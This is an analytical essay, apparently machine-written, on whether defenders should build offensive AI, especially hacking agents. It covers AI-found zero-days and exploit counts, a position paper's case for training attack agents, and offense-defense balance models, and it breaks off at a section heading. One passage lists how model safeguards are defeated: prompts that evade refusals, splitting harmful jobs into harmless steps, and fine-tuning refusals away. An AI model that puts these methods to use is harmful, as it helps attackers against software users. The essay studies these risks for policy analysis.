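# Should We Build Offensive AI Capabilities to Defend Against Them?

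## The argument and its premises

An offensive AI capability is the ability to use artificial intelligence to attack, whether by breaking into computers, destroying equipment, spreading an infection or killing people. It can take the form of a finished weapon, a software tool, a trained model or just knowledge. Governments, AI companies and academic researchers have all defended building such capabilities as a way to protect people. They argue that hostile states and criminals will soon have AI that can attack, and that nobody defends well against an attack they do not understand or cannot match. They conclude that defenders should have the capability too, preferably first.

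The argument appears in three fields. In cybersecurity it supports training AI to hack, so that defenders find security holes first. In biology it supports making or designing dangerous agents, so that vaccines and detectors exist before an attack. In military affairs it supports autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without a human deciding on each strike, on the ground that people are too slow to fight machines. Cybersecurity has the most developed version of the argument and the most public evidence, because companies already offer models that can hack, and they publish measurements of how well those models do it.

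### Some terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what its makers never intended. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about, so no patch can exist. An N-day is a vulnerability the maker knows about but many users have not yet patched.

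*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a zero-day that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw had been in the code for 27 years. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can acknowledge the pieces that arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of an acknowledged range made sense but never checked the start. That was harmless unless someone sent a start value about two billion positions away from the real one. The arithmetic then overflowed, and the system treated the start as both before the gap and after everything received so far. It deleted the only entry in its list, tried to write to that entry, and crashed. The vulnerability is the missing check together with the faulty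 arithmetic, and the exploit is the packet that carries that start value.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and the research group Epoch AI points out that an attacker needs both. The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working exploit. Much of this knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both attack and defense. Anthropic gives the example of scanning a codebase for vulnerabilities, which defenders do routinely and attackers do as the first step of a break-in.

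### The case for teaching AI to hack

The clearest published version of the argument is *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026), a position paper by computer scientists in Australia, the United States and Singapore. It starts from the economic claim that a shortage of skilled people has protected most software for more than a decade. A sophisticated exploit takes expert manual work, so attackers either concentrate on a few valuable targets or use generic tools against everybody. The paper argues that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, end this shortage.

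Zhuo and colleagues assume the adversary is a criminal who wants money, has technical skill and access to the best available AI agents, and lacks only labor. The criminal has no state backing or inside access and cannot break encryption. He tries to maximize total profit across a large and mixed population of victims and does not care about any particular one, so failed attempts hardly matter.

The paper does not write out the condition under which attacking pays. Suppose an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *V* when it succeeds. Over many attempts, attacking pays whenever *pV* > *c*. If *c* is months of an expert's time, *V* has to be very large. If an agent reduces *c* to two dollars, a one percent success rate pays on any victim worth more than two hundred dollars. Costs of roughly this order are real. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports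 that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given thirty tries at each task, reproduced known vulnerabilities in 66.7% of the programs in a benchmark, and that the thirty tries cost about $45. However, reproducing a known vulnerability falls far short of robbing someone.

Zhuo and colleagues consider five kinds of safeguard that AI developers could use to prevent misuse of their models, and find each inadequate. Developers can filter malware out of the training data, but this doesn't remove the general reasoning and programming skills that hacking draws on. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, or they split a harmful job into harmless-looking steps. Anyone who has the model's parameters can also remove the refusals with a little further training. Developers can edit the model's internal representations to suppress dangerous behavior,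 but such edits often fail in untested situations. Filters on inputs and outputs tend to miss harm spread over many steps, and they offer little protection when the attacker runs the model privately. Access controls become ineffective once a comparable open-weight model exists, because anyone can download, run and alter that model's parameters.

The authors conclude that defenders therefore need attacking agents of their own, and they propose a program for developing them. Researchers should build benchmarks that cover a whole attack, since existing ones omit steps such as chaining several exploits together. They should also move from agents that follow an expert's script to agents that learn by trial and error on cyber ranges, which are closed replicas of real networks. An exploit either works or fails, so its outcome provides a clear training signal. For governance, developers should test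 every version, assign it to a release tier based on its strength, confine attacking agents to audited ranges without internet access, and turn what the agents find into defense-only tools.

Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that attackers might not adopt AI, because break-ins require stealth and reliability and agents are erratic. They reply that early phishing kits were also unreliable but still profitable, and that automating only part of an attack already changes its economics. They also consider whether AI progress might stall, and answer that security planners should not count on that and that current models already strain existing defenses. They concede more about the difficulty of their own project. Good attack data are scarce, agents use specialist security tools badly, and the paper offers only a possible solution to the problem of keeping an expert-level hacking agent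 from being misused. Zhuo and colleagues still hold that offensive AI will exist in any case, and that defenders who decline to master it will have to "reverse-engineer" it after attacks have succeeded.

### Four premises

That last claim runs several things together. Taken apart, the argument needs all of these:

1. A rival will have the capability whatever we do.
2. Holding it reduces harm more than the best defense that does without it.
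3. Building it does not make the rival's program larger or faster.
4. The holder can contain it: keep out thieves, prevent leaks and accidents, stop insiders from misusing it, and keep the system itself within its permitted bounds.

Most of what Zhuo and colleagues write about safeguards supports premise 1. If refusals and filters cannot restrain a criminal who has a private copy of a model, the criminal will have a hacking agent whether or not a university trains one.

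Premise 2 has much less support than it seems to. The paper's stated scope is defenses "from the AI perspective", which excludes system-level defenses such as using AI to improve ordinary software security work. It therefore compares attack-trained agents only with safeguards inside models. Those safeguards were bound to lose against this adversary, because one company's refusal training has no effect on a model running on someone else's machine. The paper does not run the harder test of comparing the agents with well-built software, fast patching and good network design.

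*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* defends premise 2 more generally. This online essay is about protecting humanity from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. It proposes that a defending system needs broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against, though the author admits to not having argued the point well. According to the essay, both sides need the same understanding of the terrain, just as a burglar and a locksmith both need to know how locks work. Both also have to search for weak points. Finally, a lopsided conflict still includes evenly matched fights, as when a large army's patrol meets a small band of guerrillas and both need to shoot straight.

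The essay also gives the best reason to doubt premise 2. A defender has to ensure that a system has no vulnerabilities, whereas an attacker needs to find only one. The defender can rule out whole classes of flaw at once, though hunting for them one at a time would be hopeless. For example, the makers of formally verified software prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur, which takes skills quite unlike a hacker's. So premise 2 holds where defense consists of searching for flaws, but it is weaker where defenders can prevent them by design.

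Zhuo and colleagues do not discuss premise 3. The omission is forgivable for the adversary they consider, because a ransomware gang does not raise its budget in response to researchers in Melbourne training an agent. But when states use the argument, their opponents include foreign militaries, which the paper deliberately left out and which might raise their budgets in response.

Premise 4 is in tension with the paper's explanation of why access controls fail. The paper points out that even restricted models can leak or be replicated, but its own plan relies on restricting access to something more dangerous. The two positions are compatible if a few audited laboratories can guard a model better than a company with millions of customers can. That is plausible but needs to be shown, and it becomes harder to show as the case that safeguards always fail gets stronger.

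### Ways in which holding a capability could protect

"Reduces harm" in premise 2 can mean quite different things, and people who agree on the phrase may be defending different programs.

The holder of an offensive capability can use it to find and fix flaws, which is the use Zhuo and colleagues mainly have in mind. A holder can also keep attack tools in reserve, typically exploits for unreported flaws, to spy on or disrupt an enemy later. A third use is threat characterization, which means making or testing a weapon or a pathogen to learn what a defense must withstand. Finally, a holder may want to fight an opponent with the same kind of weapon, or to deter an attack by threatening to hit back, which strategists call deterrence by punishment.

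Evidence for one of these seldom carries over to another. For example, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days. It published the results with *Project Glasswing* (2026), a program that gave the model to eleven partner organizations and more than 40 others so that they could secure their software. The results are good evidence that AI can find flaws, but only partial evidence that the flaws get fixed, since fewer than 1% had been fully patched when Carlini and colleagues wrote. If anything, they are evidence against an agency keeping exploits in reserve, because the agency can no longer use a flaw once the software's maker patches it, and keeping the flaw secret leaves its own country's hospitals running vulnerable software.

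The Glasswing results also don't support the case for making a virus more transmissible in order to study it. The benefit of that research depends on whether the laboratory's virus resembles what an enemy would use, and on whether anyone can turn the knowledge into a vaccine in time, since protection against a virus can't be distributed like a software patch.

The threat of retaliation in kind deters an opponent only if the opponent knows or suspects what the holder can do, but an exploit held in reserve is most useful while nobody suspects it. Retaliation also does not involve fixing vulnerabilities. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on European product-security law, argues that attacker and defender draw on the same AI capability. It cites a series of 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3%. The difference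 stopped being statistically significant once a defense had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion. Nothing in the result suggests that the defenders would have done better by striking back instead of patching, so it does not support the case for cyber retaliation.

### Researching, building, testing, holding, using

The word "build" in the question also covers several acts. Researching a capability means working out how an attack would go, and may lead to nothing more than a paper. Building means producing the tool, model or agent. Testing means running it to see what it can do. Holding means keeping it available, and using means turning it on an opponent. An argument for one of these acts may not justify the next. For example, someone can support testing whether models help people make pathogens and still oppose making the pathogens.

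General-purpose AI blurs these lines because some of its capabilities are by-products of general skill, which appear whether or not the developer wants them. Others are purpose-built, meaning that the developer deliberately trained for them.

Anthropic attributes the hacking ability of Mythos Preview to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed in its own tests that the model was more capable than its predecessors and could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable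 networks. The only evidence for the ability's origin is Anthropic's own account, and the word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that related training contributed. By 2025 the company had already assigned researchers to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws, while avoiding work on advanced exploits and malware.

A later model makes the account easier to believe. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally kept cyber tasks out of the training of both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The hacking scores rose steeply from one to the other all the same. The figures come from the system card that Anthropic published for Opus 5, and the tests ran with safeguards switched off:

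| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits among those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 tries | 22 | 131 | 221 |

So leaving the subject out of training does not keep the ability out of the model. Developers may have other ways to limit the ability. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* mentions that Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing cyber ability during that model's training.

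In February 2026 Zhuo and colleagues listed the discovery of zero-days by specially trained agents as an underexplored field and called for work on it. By April a general-purpose model was finding thousands of them. The ability had arrived without anyone having to decide to build a hacking system, but Anthropic still had to decide whether to train it further or suppress it, how to test it, and whom to give it to. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name the model's skill at building exploits as a primary reason for giving it to selected partners only. OpenAI chose differently with its model GPT-5.4-Cyber and, as SecurityBrief UK reports, set out to reach thousands of defenders after checking who they were. Anthropic later released one model in two forms. It offers Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards that block high-risk work in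 biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 to a narrower group. Anthropic also reports that it used Mythos Preview heavily inside the company for coding and other work, even while withholding that model from the public.

A model trained to be good enough at programming gains some offensive capability as a by-product. This strengthens the claim that rivals will have the capability anyway, but it weakens defenders' claim that they need to train models specifically for offense.

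Biology is a less clear case. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A model could provide such help without anyone having trained it to. In its assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic warns that automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive, although it judges the model too weak in original ideas and strategic judgment to replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons. An armed drone, by contrast, is purpose-built almost by definition, because someone has to arm it even though general AI may supply the software that recognizes a vehicle.

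### When building is justified

Defenders of a program often compare it with doing nothing, and almost any program looks good that way. The proper comparison is with the best thing one could do instead. Write *D* for the expected damage from attacks if one holds the capability, with the cost of the program included, *R* for the expected loss from rivals' reactions to it, and *E* for the expected loss from its escape. Let *L*(*a*) be the total expected loss under an alternative *a* that does without the capability. Then one should build only if

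$$D + R + E < \min_a L(a)$$

Doing nothing is one of the alternatives on the right, and rarely the best.

An invented example shows how the two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose that doing nothing leads to an expected loss of 100. With an offensive program, the damage from attacks falls to 60, but rivals' reactions add 10 and the risk of escape adds 15, for a total of 85. The program is better than doing nothing. But if rewriting the most exposed software and patching faster would bring the loss to 70, the program is worse than that alternative. Its supporters may fairly object that one could do both, and the rule should count the combination as a way of holding the capability. If doing both brings the damage from attacks down to 50, the total is 75, still worse than 70, because the capability prevents 20 in damage but adds 25 through rivals' reactions and the risk of escape.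 If those had added only 10, doing both would have been the better choice.

The rule is less strict than the four premises because it treats them as matters of degree. If premises 3 and 4 hold exactly, *R* and *E* are zero and only the protective benefit counts. If they hold roughly, a large benefit can still outweigh some leakage and some provocation. The size of the worst case also matters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing a pathogen that kills ten million people is an expected loss of ten thousand lives, so a program with that risk must save more than ten thousand lives to have a net benefit. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. A government that counts only its own citizens will leave out the foreign hospital that a stolen tool shuts down, and will build more than a government that counts everyone.

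For a by-product capability, the rule applies to each further step. If the purpose is to find flaws and fix them, Mythos 5 should be compared with Opus 5, which finds flaws in about as many programs but is much worse at exploiting them. One argument for the stronger model is that a working exploit proves a flaw is dangerous, which helps a maintainer with hundreds of reports decide which to fix first. Zhuo and colleagues make a similar point when they call for agents to predict which vulnerabilities attackers will really use. Anyone who defends the stronger model on these grounds has to weigh the value of that sorting against the increase from 131 to 221 working Firefox exploits.

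## What the offense-defense balance measures and how it shifts

Political scientists call the ease of attack compared with defense the offense-defense balance. Whether an offensive capability protects its holder depends partly on this balance and on how it shifts when both sides get better tools. Robert Jervis made the idea central to the study of war in 1978, in work on how states that arm for their own safety can frighten each other into fighting. People who write about AI now apply it to hackers and pathogens as well as armies, usually to forecast that AI will favor one side.

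### A ratio of costs

The simplest definition of the offense-defense balance is a ratio of investments. Sean Lynn-Jones, an editor of the journal *International Security*, gave an example in 1995. If a state must spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a defender that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, similarly define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. On either definition, a higher ratio means defense is easier.

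The definitions differ in a way that matters for AI. Lynn-Jones's definition gives the same ratio at every level of spending, so if an attacker needs at least $3 million to defeat a $1 million defense, it needs at least $6 million to defeat a $2 million defense. Glaser and Kaufmann compare the attacker's costs with what the defender has deployed, so their ratio can change as the defender spends more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out this difference and built a theory on it. They also objected that both definitions treat an attack as either working or failing, whereas a campaign of cyberattacks on a power grid might partly succeed.

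A military rule of thumb also uses the figure 3:1, but it says that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength only at the point where it tries to break through. An army no larger than its opponent's can achieve that by massing its troops there.

### Why the ratio is hard to use

By 1998 critics were complaining that scholars shared no definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that the critics had exaggerated how hard the balance was to measure. James Davis, Bernard Finel and Stacie Goddard challenged the theory's defenders again in letters published with replies as *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (1999). The dispute did not produce one agreed theory. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001), Lynn-Jones suggested speaking of "offense-defense theories" in the plural.

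Measurement is worse in cybersecurity. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation vary by six orders of magnitude. A ratio with that cost as its numerator could be off by a factor of a million, so it can't support many conclusions.

Another difficulty is that the same forces often serve both attack and defense. A tank can hold a line or cross a border, so either of two rivals could attack the other, and the pair has two balances, one for each direction of attack. The online essay *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* gives an example with two invented countries. To seize half of Nationplace, Countryland must spend three times as much as Nationplace spends on preventing it, a ratio of 3:1. To do the same to Countryland, Nationplace needs to spend only a sixth of what Countryland spends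 on defense, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, which favors offense overall, and both countries have a reason to strike first even though Nationplace is easy to defend.

The same essay warns that defensive technology is not always safe to build. In its example, Countryland fortifies its borders, which helps it defend against Nationplace. But a third country, Stateground, has contagious biological weapons that it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The fortified borders reduce that risk, which makes an attack more attractive. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that a technology that helps defense in one conflict can hurt it in another.

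The balance also depends on skill and organization, which a count of weapons leaves out. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, compares what each side gains from an operation, minus its costs, and applies this to Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. Stuxnet exploited four zero-days in Windows, but by Slayton's account the main expense was intelligence. The attackers needed to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, and engineers mostly share such knowledge without writing it down. Slayton concludes that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. But both sides valued the program at far more than they spent, so a high cost would not necessarily deter another attacker.

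Slayton blames most successful break-ins on poor management by defenders, who often fail to use their complete access to their own systems, check software for common errors before release, or keep it updated. She attributes most of the cost on both sides to skilled labor. AI agents now supply some of that labor cheaply, which lowers the cost of finding flaws more than the cost of learning how a particular plant runs its centrifuges.

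Slayton's policy advice bears on premise 2, that holding the capability reduces harm more than the best defense without it. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she says that attackers and defenders need very similar skills. Zhuo and colleagues use the same observation to justify training AI agents to hack, but Slayton concludes that a state can stay ready for offense by working on defense, and doesn't need to attack adversaries for practice or stockpile unreported flaws. She does recommend controlled attacks on one's own systems, so she objects only to some uses of offensive skill.

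### More investment on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They use a contest success function, which economists developed to relate what each side puts into a conflict to how it turns out. Let *A* be the attacker's investment and *D* the defender's (not the damage that *D* stood for in the rule for building). If *S* measures the attacker's success, the function gives the success to expect from any pair of investments:

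$$E[S] = F(A, D)$$

Investment can mean money, capability (such as the number of divisions or the number of flaws found), or the value each side gives up to take part. Success can mean territory captured, missiles that hit, or anything else the attacker wants.

Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance from this function. The ratio-for-success takes a target level of success *S*\* and divides the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that reaches the target. The success-from-a-ratio fixes the ratio *R*\* between the defender's investment and the attacker's, for example at one to one, and gives the attacker's success as both grow:

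$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}} \qquad\qquad F_{R^*}(D) = F\!\left(\frac{D}{R^*}, D\right)$$

For both measures, a higher number means that attack is easier, the reverse of Lynn-Jones's convention. A conflict has offensive scaling if the measure keeps rising as investment grows, and defensive scaling if it keeps falling. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that many conflicts have what they call OD-scaling, in which growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

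An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France's Maginot Line failed in 1940 partly because it was incomplete. The fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border, in significant part because of cost, and Germany invaded through the gap.

Their model of a ground invasion has ten points where the attacker might strike. No more than one unit of troops can usefully fight at one point, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength there to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 units in the fighting and gets 0.8 through. If each side has two or three units, 1.2 get through.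 With four each, 0.8 get through. With five each, the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker can't bring enough troops to win at any of them, and nothing gets through.

The Normandy landings of 1944 had some of these features. Allied deception led the German army to guard many possible landing sites, so the Allies could outnumber it on the beaches they chose. One of those beaches was already congested with Allied troops. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that if both armies had been much larger, Germany could have defended every plausible site more easily, while the Allies would have had little room to land more troops at once.

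### Hunting for zero-days

Their second model concerns software, and it applies almost directly to AI that finds vulnerabilities. A system contains *N* flaws. The attacker and the defender search for them independently, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left. A flaw gives the attacker a zero-day only if the defender has missed it. The attacker finds min(*N*, *A*) flaws, and the defender misses each of them with probability (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

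$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

Suppose a system has ten flaws and both sides put the same effort into finding them. At an effort of 2, the attacker finds two flaws and the defender misses 80% of all flaws, so the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. At 5, the expected number rises to 2.5. At 8, the attacker finds eight flaws, but the defender misses only 20% of them, so the expected number falls back to 1.6. At 10, the defender finds every flaw, so the attacker has no zero-days.

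The number of zero-days peaks when each side finds half of the flaws. Below that point, most of the new flaws an attacker finds with more effort are ones the defender has missed, while most of those a defender finds are ones the attacker didn't have. When each side's effort is 2, one more unit of attack adds 0.8 zero-days and one more unit of defense removes only 0.2. When each side's effort is 8, one more unit of attack adds only 0.2 and one more unit of defense removes 0.8.

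A single ratio like Lynn-Jones's cannot describe this contest, because the effort an attacker needs is not proportional to the defender's. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs an effort of 1.25 against a defender at 2, 2 against a defender at 5, and 5 against a defender at 8. Once the defender's effort is above 9, no amount of attacker effort is enough.

Overlap between what the two sides find helps the defender, because fixing a shared flaw wastes the attacker's work on it. If each side independently finds five of the ten flaws, the attacker is left with 2.5 zero-days on average. The attacker has none if both sides find the same five, and five if they find different ones. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that overlap is so rare that defenders' searches hardly affect attackers. That fits the model at low levels of effort. When each side independently finds two flaws,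 the defender's search only reduces the attacker's zero-days from two to 1.6 on average.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think that different highly optimized automated tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than different human experts do. If so, a defender who runs the attacker's model, or a similar one, could expect to find many of the flaws the attacker will find. This is a fairly good argument for giving defenders the same tools as attackers, though its strength depends on how much the searches overlap.

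### New flaws and missing patches

The model assumes a fixed set of flaws, but programmers add new ones all the time. If the software grows until it has twenty flaws while both sides stay at an effort of 10, the attacker goes from no zero-days to five, the most possible with equal effort in a system of that size. Lohn expects AI to leave defenders with more code to protect, and more complicated code. Garfinkel and Dafoe forecast that, in the long run, automated search would decisively favor defense if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

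Patching is a more immediate problem. The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which is true only if somebody writes a patch and users install it. Suppose that defenders fix a share *q* of the flaws they find. For efforts up to *N*, the number of flaws the attacker can use becomes *A*(*N* − *qD*)/*N*. Some of these are N-days by then, but they work just as well. For a system with ten flaws, the results are:

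| Effort by each side | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

If defenders fix half or less of what they find, attackers keep gaining as everyone's search tools improve. The speed of repair therefore matters at least as much as skill at searching. Lohn observes that installing patches has historically taken much longer than writing them. Updates can require downtime, annoy users or cause outages, and some hardware flaws have no easy fix. He sees more room for AI to help by testing updates than by writing them faster. The patching rate of under 1% for Mythos Preview's early finds would put *q* near zero, although a rate from the first weeks of a program is weak evidence of its final rate.

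Defenders also can't tell from a large number of discoveries which side of the peak they have reached, because nobody knows *N*, the total number of flaws. They can estimate it roughly from the overlap between two searches. In the model, two independent searches have *AD*/*N* flaws in common on average, so if two teams find 50 flaws each and five are the same, they should suspect that there are about 500 in all. Teams with similar tools will find more of the same flaws and will therefore underestimate how many remain.

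### When defenders can catch up

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling, though it can also arise without them. They use "attack vectors" to mean the separate routes an attacker can use, such as points on a front or flaws in a program.

- *Local defense superiority*: an attack on a fully covered vector achieves almost nothing.
- *Defensive saturation*: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every vector.
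- *Gap exploitation*: at some lower level of investment, the attacker covers at least one vector so much better than the defender that some of the attack is likely to get through.
- *Aggregative success*: the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it fails on every vector, and something that matters if it succeeds on any of them.

The invasion and software models meet all four. Missile defense probably does not. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that relies on interceptor missiles, each of which destroys its target with probability *P*. An attacking missile that survives hits the ship with probability *Q*. If the defender divides its interceptors evenly, the expected number of hits is

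$$E[S] = Q \times A \times (1 - P)^{D/A}$$

With illustrative values of 0.8 for *P* and 0.5 for *Q*, and one interceptor for each missile, ten missiles score one hit on average and a hundred score ten. With two interceptors per missile, ten missiles score only 0.2 hits, but a hundred still score two. The saturation condition fails because stopping every missile would take a wall of interceptors around the ship. The interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another, and a ship can carry only so many. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth in missile numbers on both sides to keep favoring the attacker.

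Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure about drone swarms. Defending drones could coordinate their movements, hover in place and take on several attackers in turn, so they might fill the air around a target as interceptors can't. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger swarms to help attackers at first, and consider an eventual shift toward defense plausible but far from certain. Their analysis covers only cases where other drones are the main defense, so it is less useful if defenders rely mostly on guns.

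They leave attacks with pathogens to future research, but the conditions still suggest what a defense would need to do. A laboratory that makes one dangerous virus and develops a vaccine against it has covered one attack vector. The defense reaches saturation only if such work, or something broader, can cover every agent an attacker might realistically use.

### Whether cyber conflict has one balance

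Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that a single verdict on whether cyber conflict favors attackers or defenders is possible or would be very useful. He collected nine arguments for each side and 48 propositions about the general character of cyber conflict, then considered how different degrees of AI progress would affect each. He identified 44 possible effects but did not reach an overall answer.

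Some of the effects favor defenders. They can run large AI models on their own machines and give them all the data they want, while an intruder has to work with limited computing power on the victim's machine or risk detection by sending data out. Other effects favor attackers. An organization that replaces employees with AI agents removes people who fall for tricks, but it adds software that an attacker can manipulate remotely, and it may lose the staff who could have run operations by hand after a failure.

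Lohn also finds that people use the balance to mean different things, including cost, damage, influence over an opponent and inconvenience. These can move in opposite directions. Defenders who think attack has become too easy may withdraw a service before anyone attacks it, just as many places do without online voting because it would be hard to protect. The number of successful attacks would then stay low, but the public would lose a valuable service, and a count of zero-days would not measure that loss.

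Lohn calls his own assessments preliminary, and he wrote them before general-purpose models were finding thousands of zero-days. He doesn't really contradict Garfinkel and Dafoe, because they also define a balance only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Their software model covers only the search for unknown flaws, so it can't show whether AI will make hospitals safer from extortion, which also depends on stolen passwords, backups and how quickly staff notice an intruder.

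One of Lohn's 44 effects is a reason to build offensive AI. If capable attacking agents became widely available, defenders could use them to test products before release and hold back the ones that failed. This would work only if companies were willing to delay a release when under pressure to ship.

### The argument from history

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues from the historical record that enormous technological change has had little lasting effect on how well attackers do. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per capita vary a great deal from year to year but show almost no trend between 1400 and 2013. Tabarrok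 thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to break this pattern.

He suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker also has to defend. Invaders must hold what they conquer, and hackers need secure computers of their own, so a technology that helps only attack or only defense shifts the balance less than it seems to. A follow-up essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that defenders respond to new threats. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the carrier.

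This is a useful corrective to forecasts that leave out the response to a new weapon. But the statistics are weak evidence about the balance itself. Deaths in war depend on how long governments keep fighting as well as on how easy it is to attack. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire strongly favored defense, yet millions of soldiers still died. Online losses are a similarly poor measure, because people tend to put valuable things on the internet only once they think they can protect them. A stable average is also little comfort if the swings around it are large. A defender who will be safe in ten years still has to get through the next two, and after an engineered pandemic, losses may never return to the average.

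Military writers who look at tactics instead of totals see the balance shift much more. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes a balance that shifts constantly because of social, economic and political changes as well as technology.

Scholars also disagree about whether a shift toward offense makes war more likely. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), James Fearon examines changes in military technology and organization and finds the reverse of the usual view that it does. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's summary of his argument, easier attack on land can make the outcome of a war less predictable, which leads cautious leaders to hold back. In a formal model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are best off when defense is very strong, but as attack gets easier, their welfare first falls and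 then rises. Correctly predicting that AI would help attackers would therefore not be enough to predict how much fighting to expect.

### What a decision to build depends on

Offensive research does not always help defense, although its supporters often say it does because defenders learn from it. In the missile case, growth on both sides keeps producing more hits. In software, the effect depends on how many flaws defenders already find and how many they fix. It also depends on what the holder does with the capability. In the software model, *D* counts only flaws that the defender finds in order to fix them, so an agency that keeps its discoveries secret adds nothing to *D*.

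We can use the formula to compare specific decisions. Suppose again that the system has ten flaws and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. Both sides start at an effort of 2, and the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days. The defender then trains a better model and reaches 5. As long as the attacker doesn't have that model, the expected number falls to 1.0. If the attacker steals it and also reaches 5, the number rises to 2.5, which is worse than the 1.6 before the defender trained the model.

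If both sides instead start at 5, there are 2.5 zero-days. A better model raises the defender to 8 and cuts the number of zero-days to 1.0. If a theft then brings the attacker to 8 too, the number rises to only 1.6, so the program still leaves the defender better off. A theft does much less harm near saturation because little is left for the attacker to find.

Both comparisons assume that the attacker would not have improved without the defender's program. Suppose the attacker would have gone from 2 to 5 anyway. A defender who stayed at 2 would then face 4.0 zero-days, and building the model would reduce that to 2.5. The program ends at 2.5 either way, but it does harm if the attacker needed the defender's work to reach 5 and good otherwise.

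## Will adversaries build it anyway?

Premise 1 is that a rival will have the capability whatever we do. It combines three claims: the rival wants the capability, can get it soon, and would get it just as soon without our work. Evidence for one of these may not support the others. If a hostile state starts a program, that shows it wants the capability, but not that it will succeed or that it isn't copying ours.

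Governments have had to judge such claims before, often with poor information. The United States feared a German atomic bomb in the 1940s and a Soviet lead in missiles in the late 1950s, and it overestimated its rival both times.

### The German bomb

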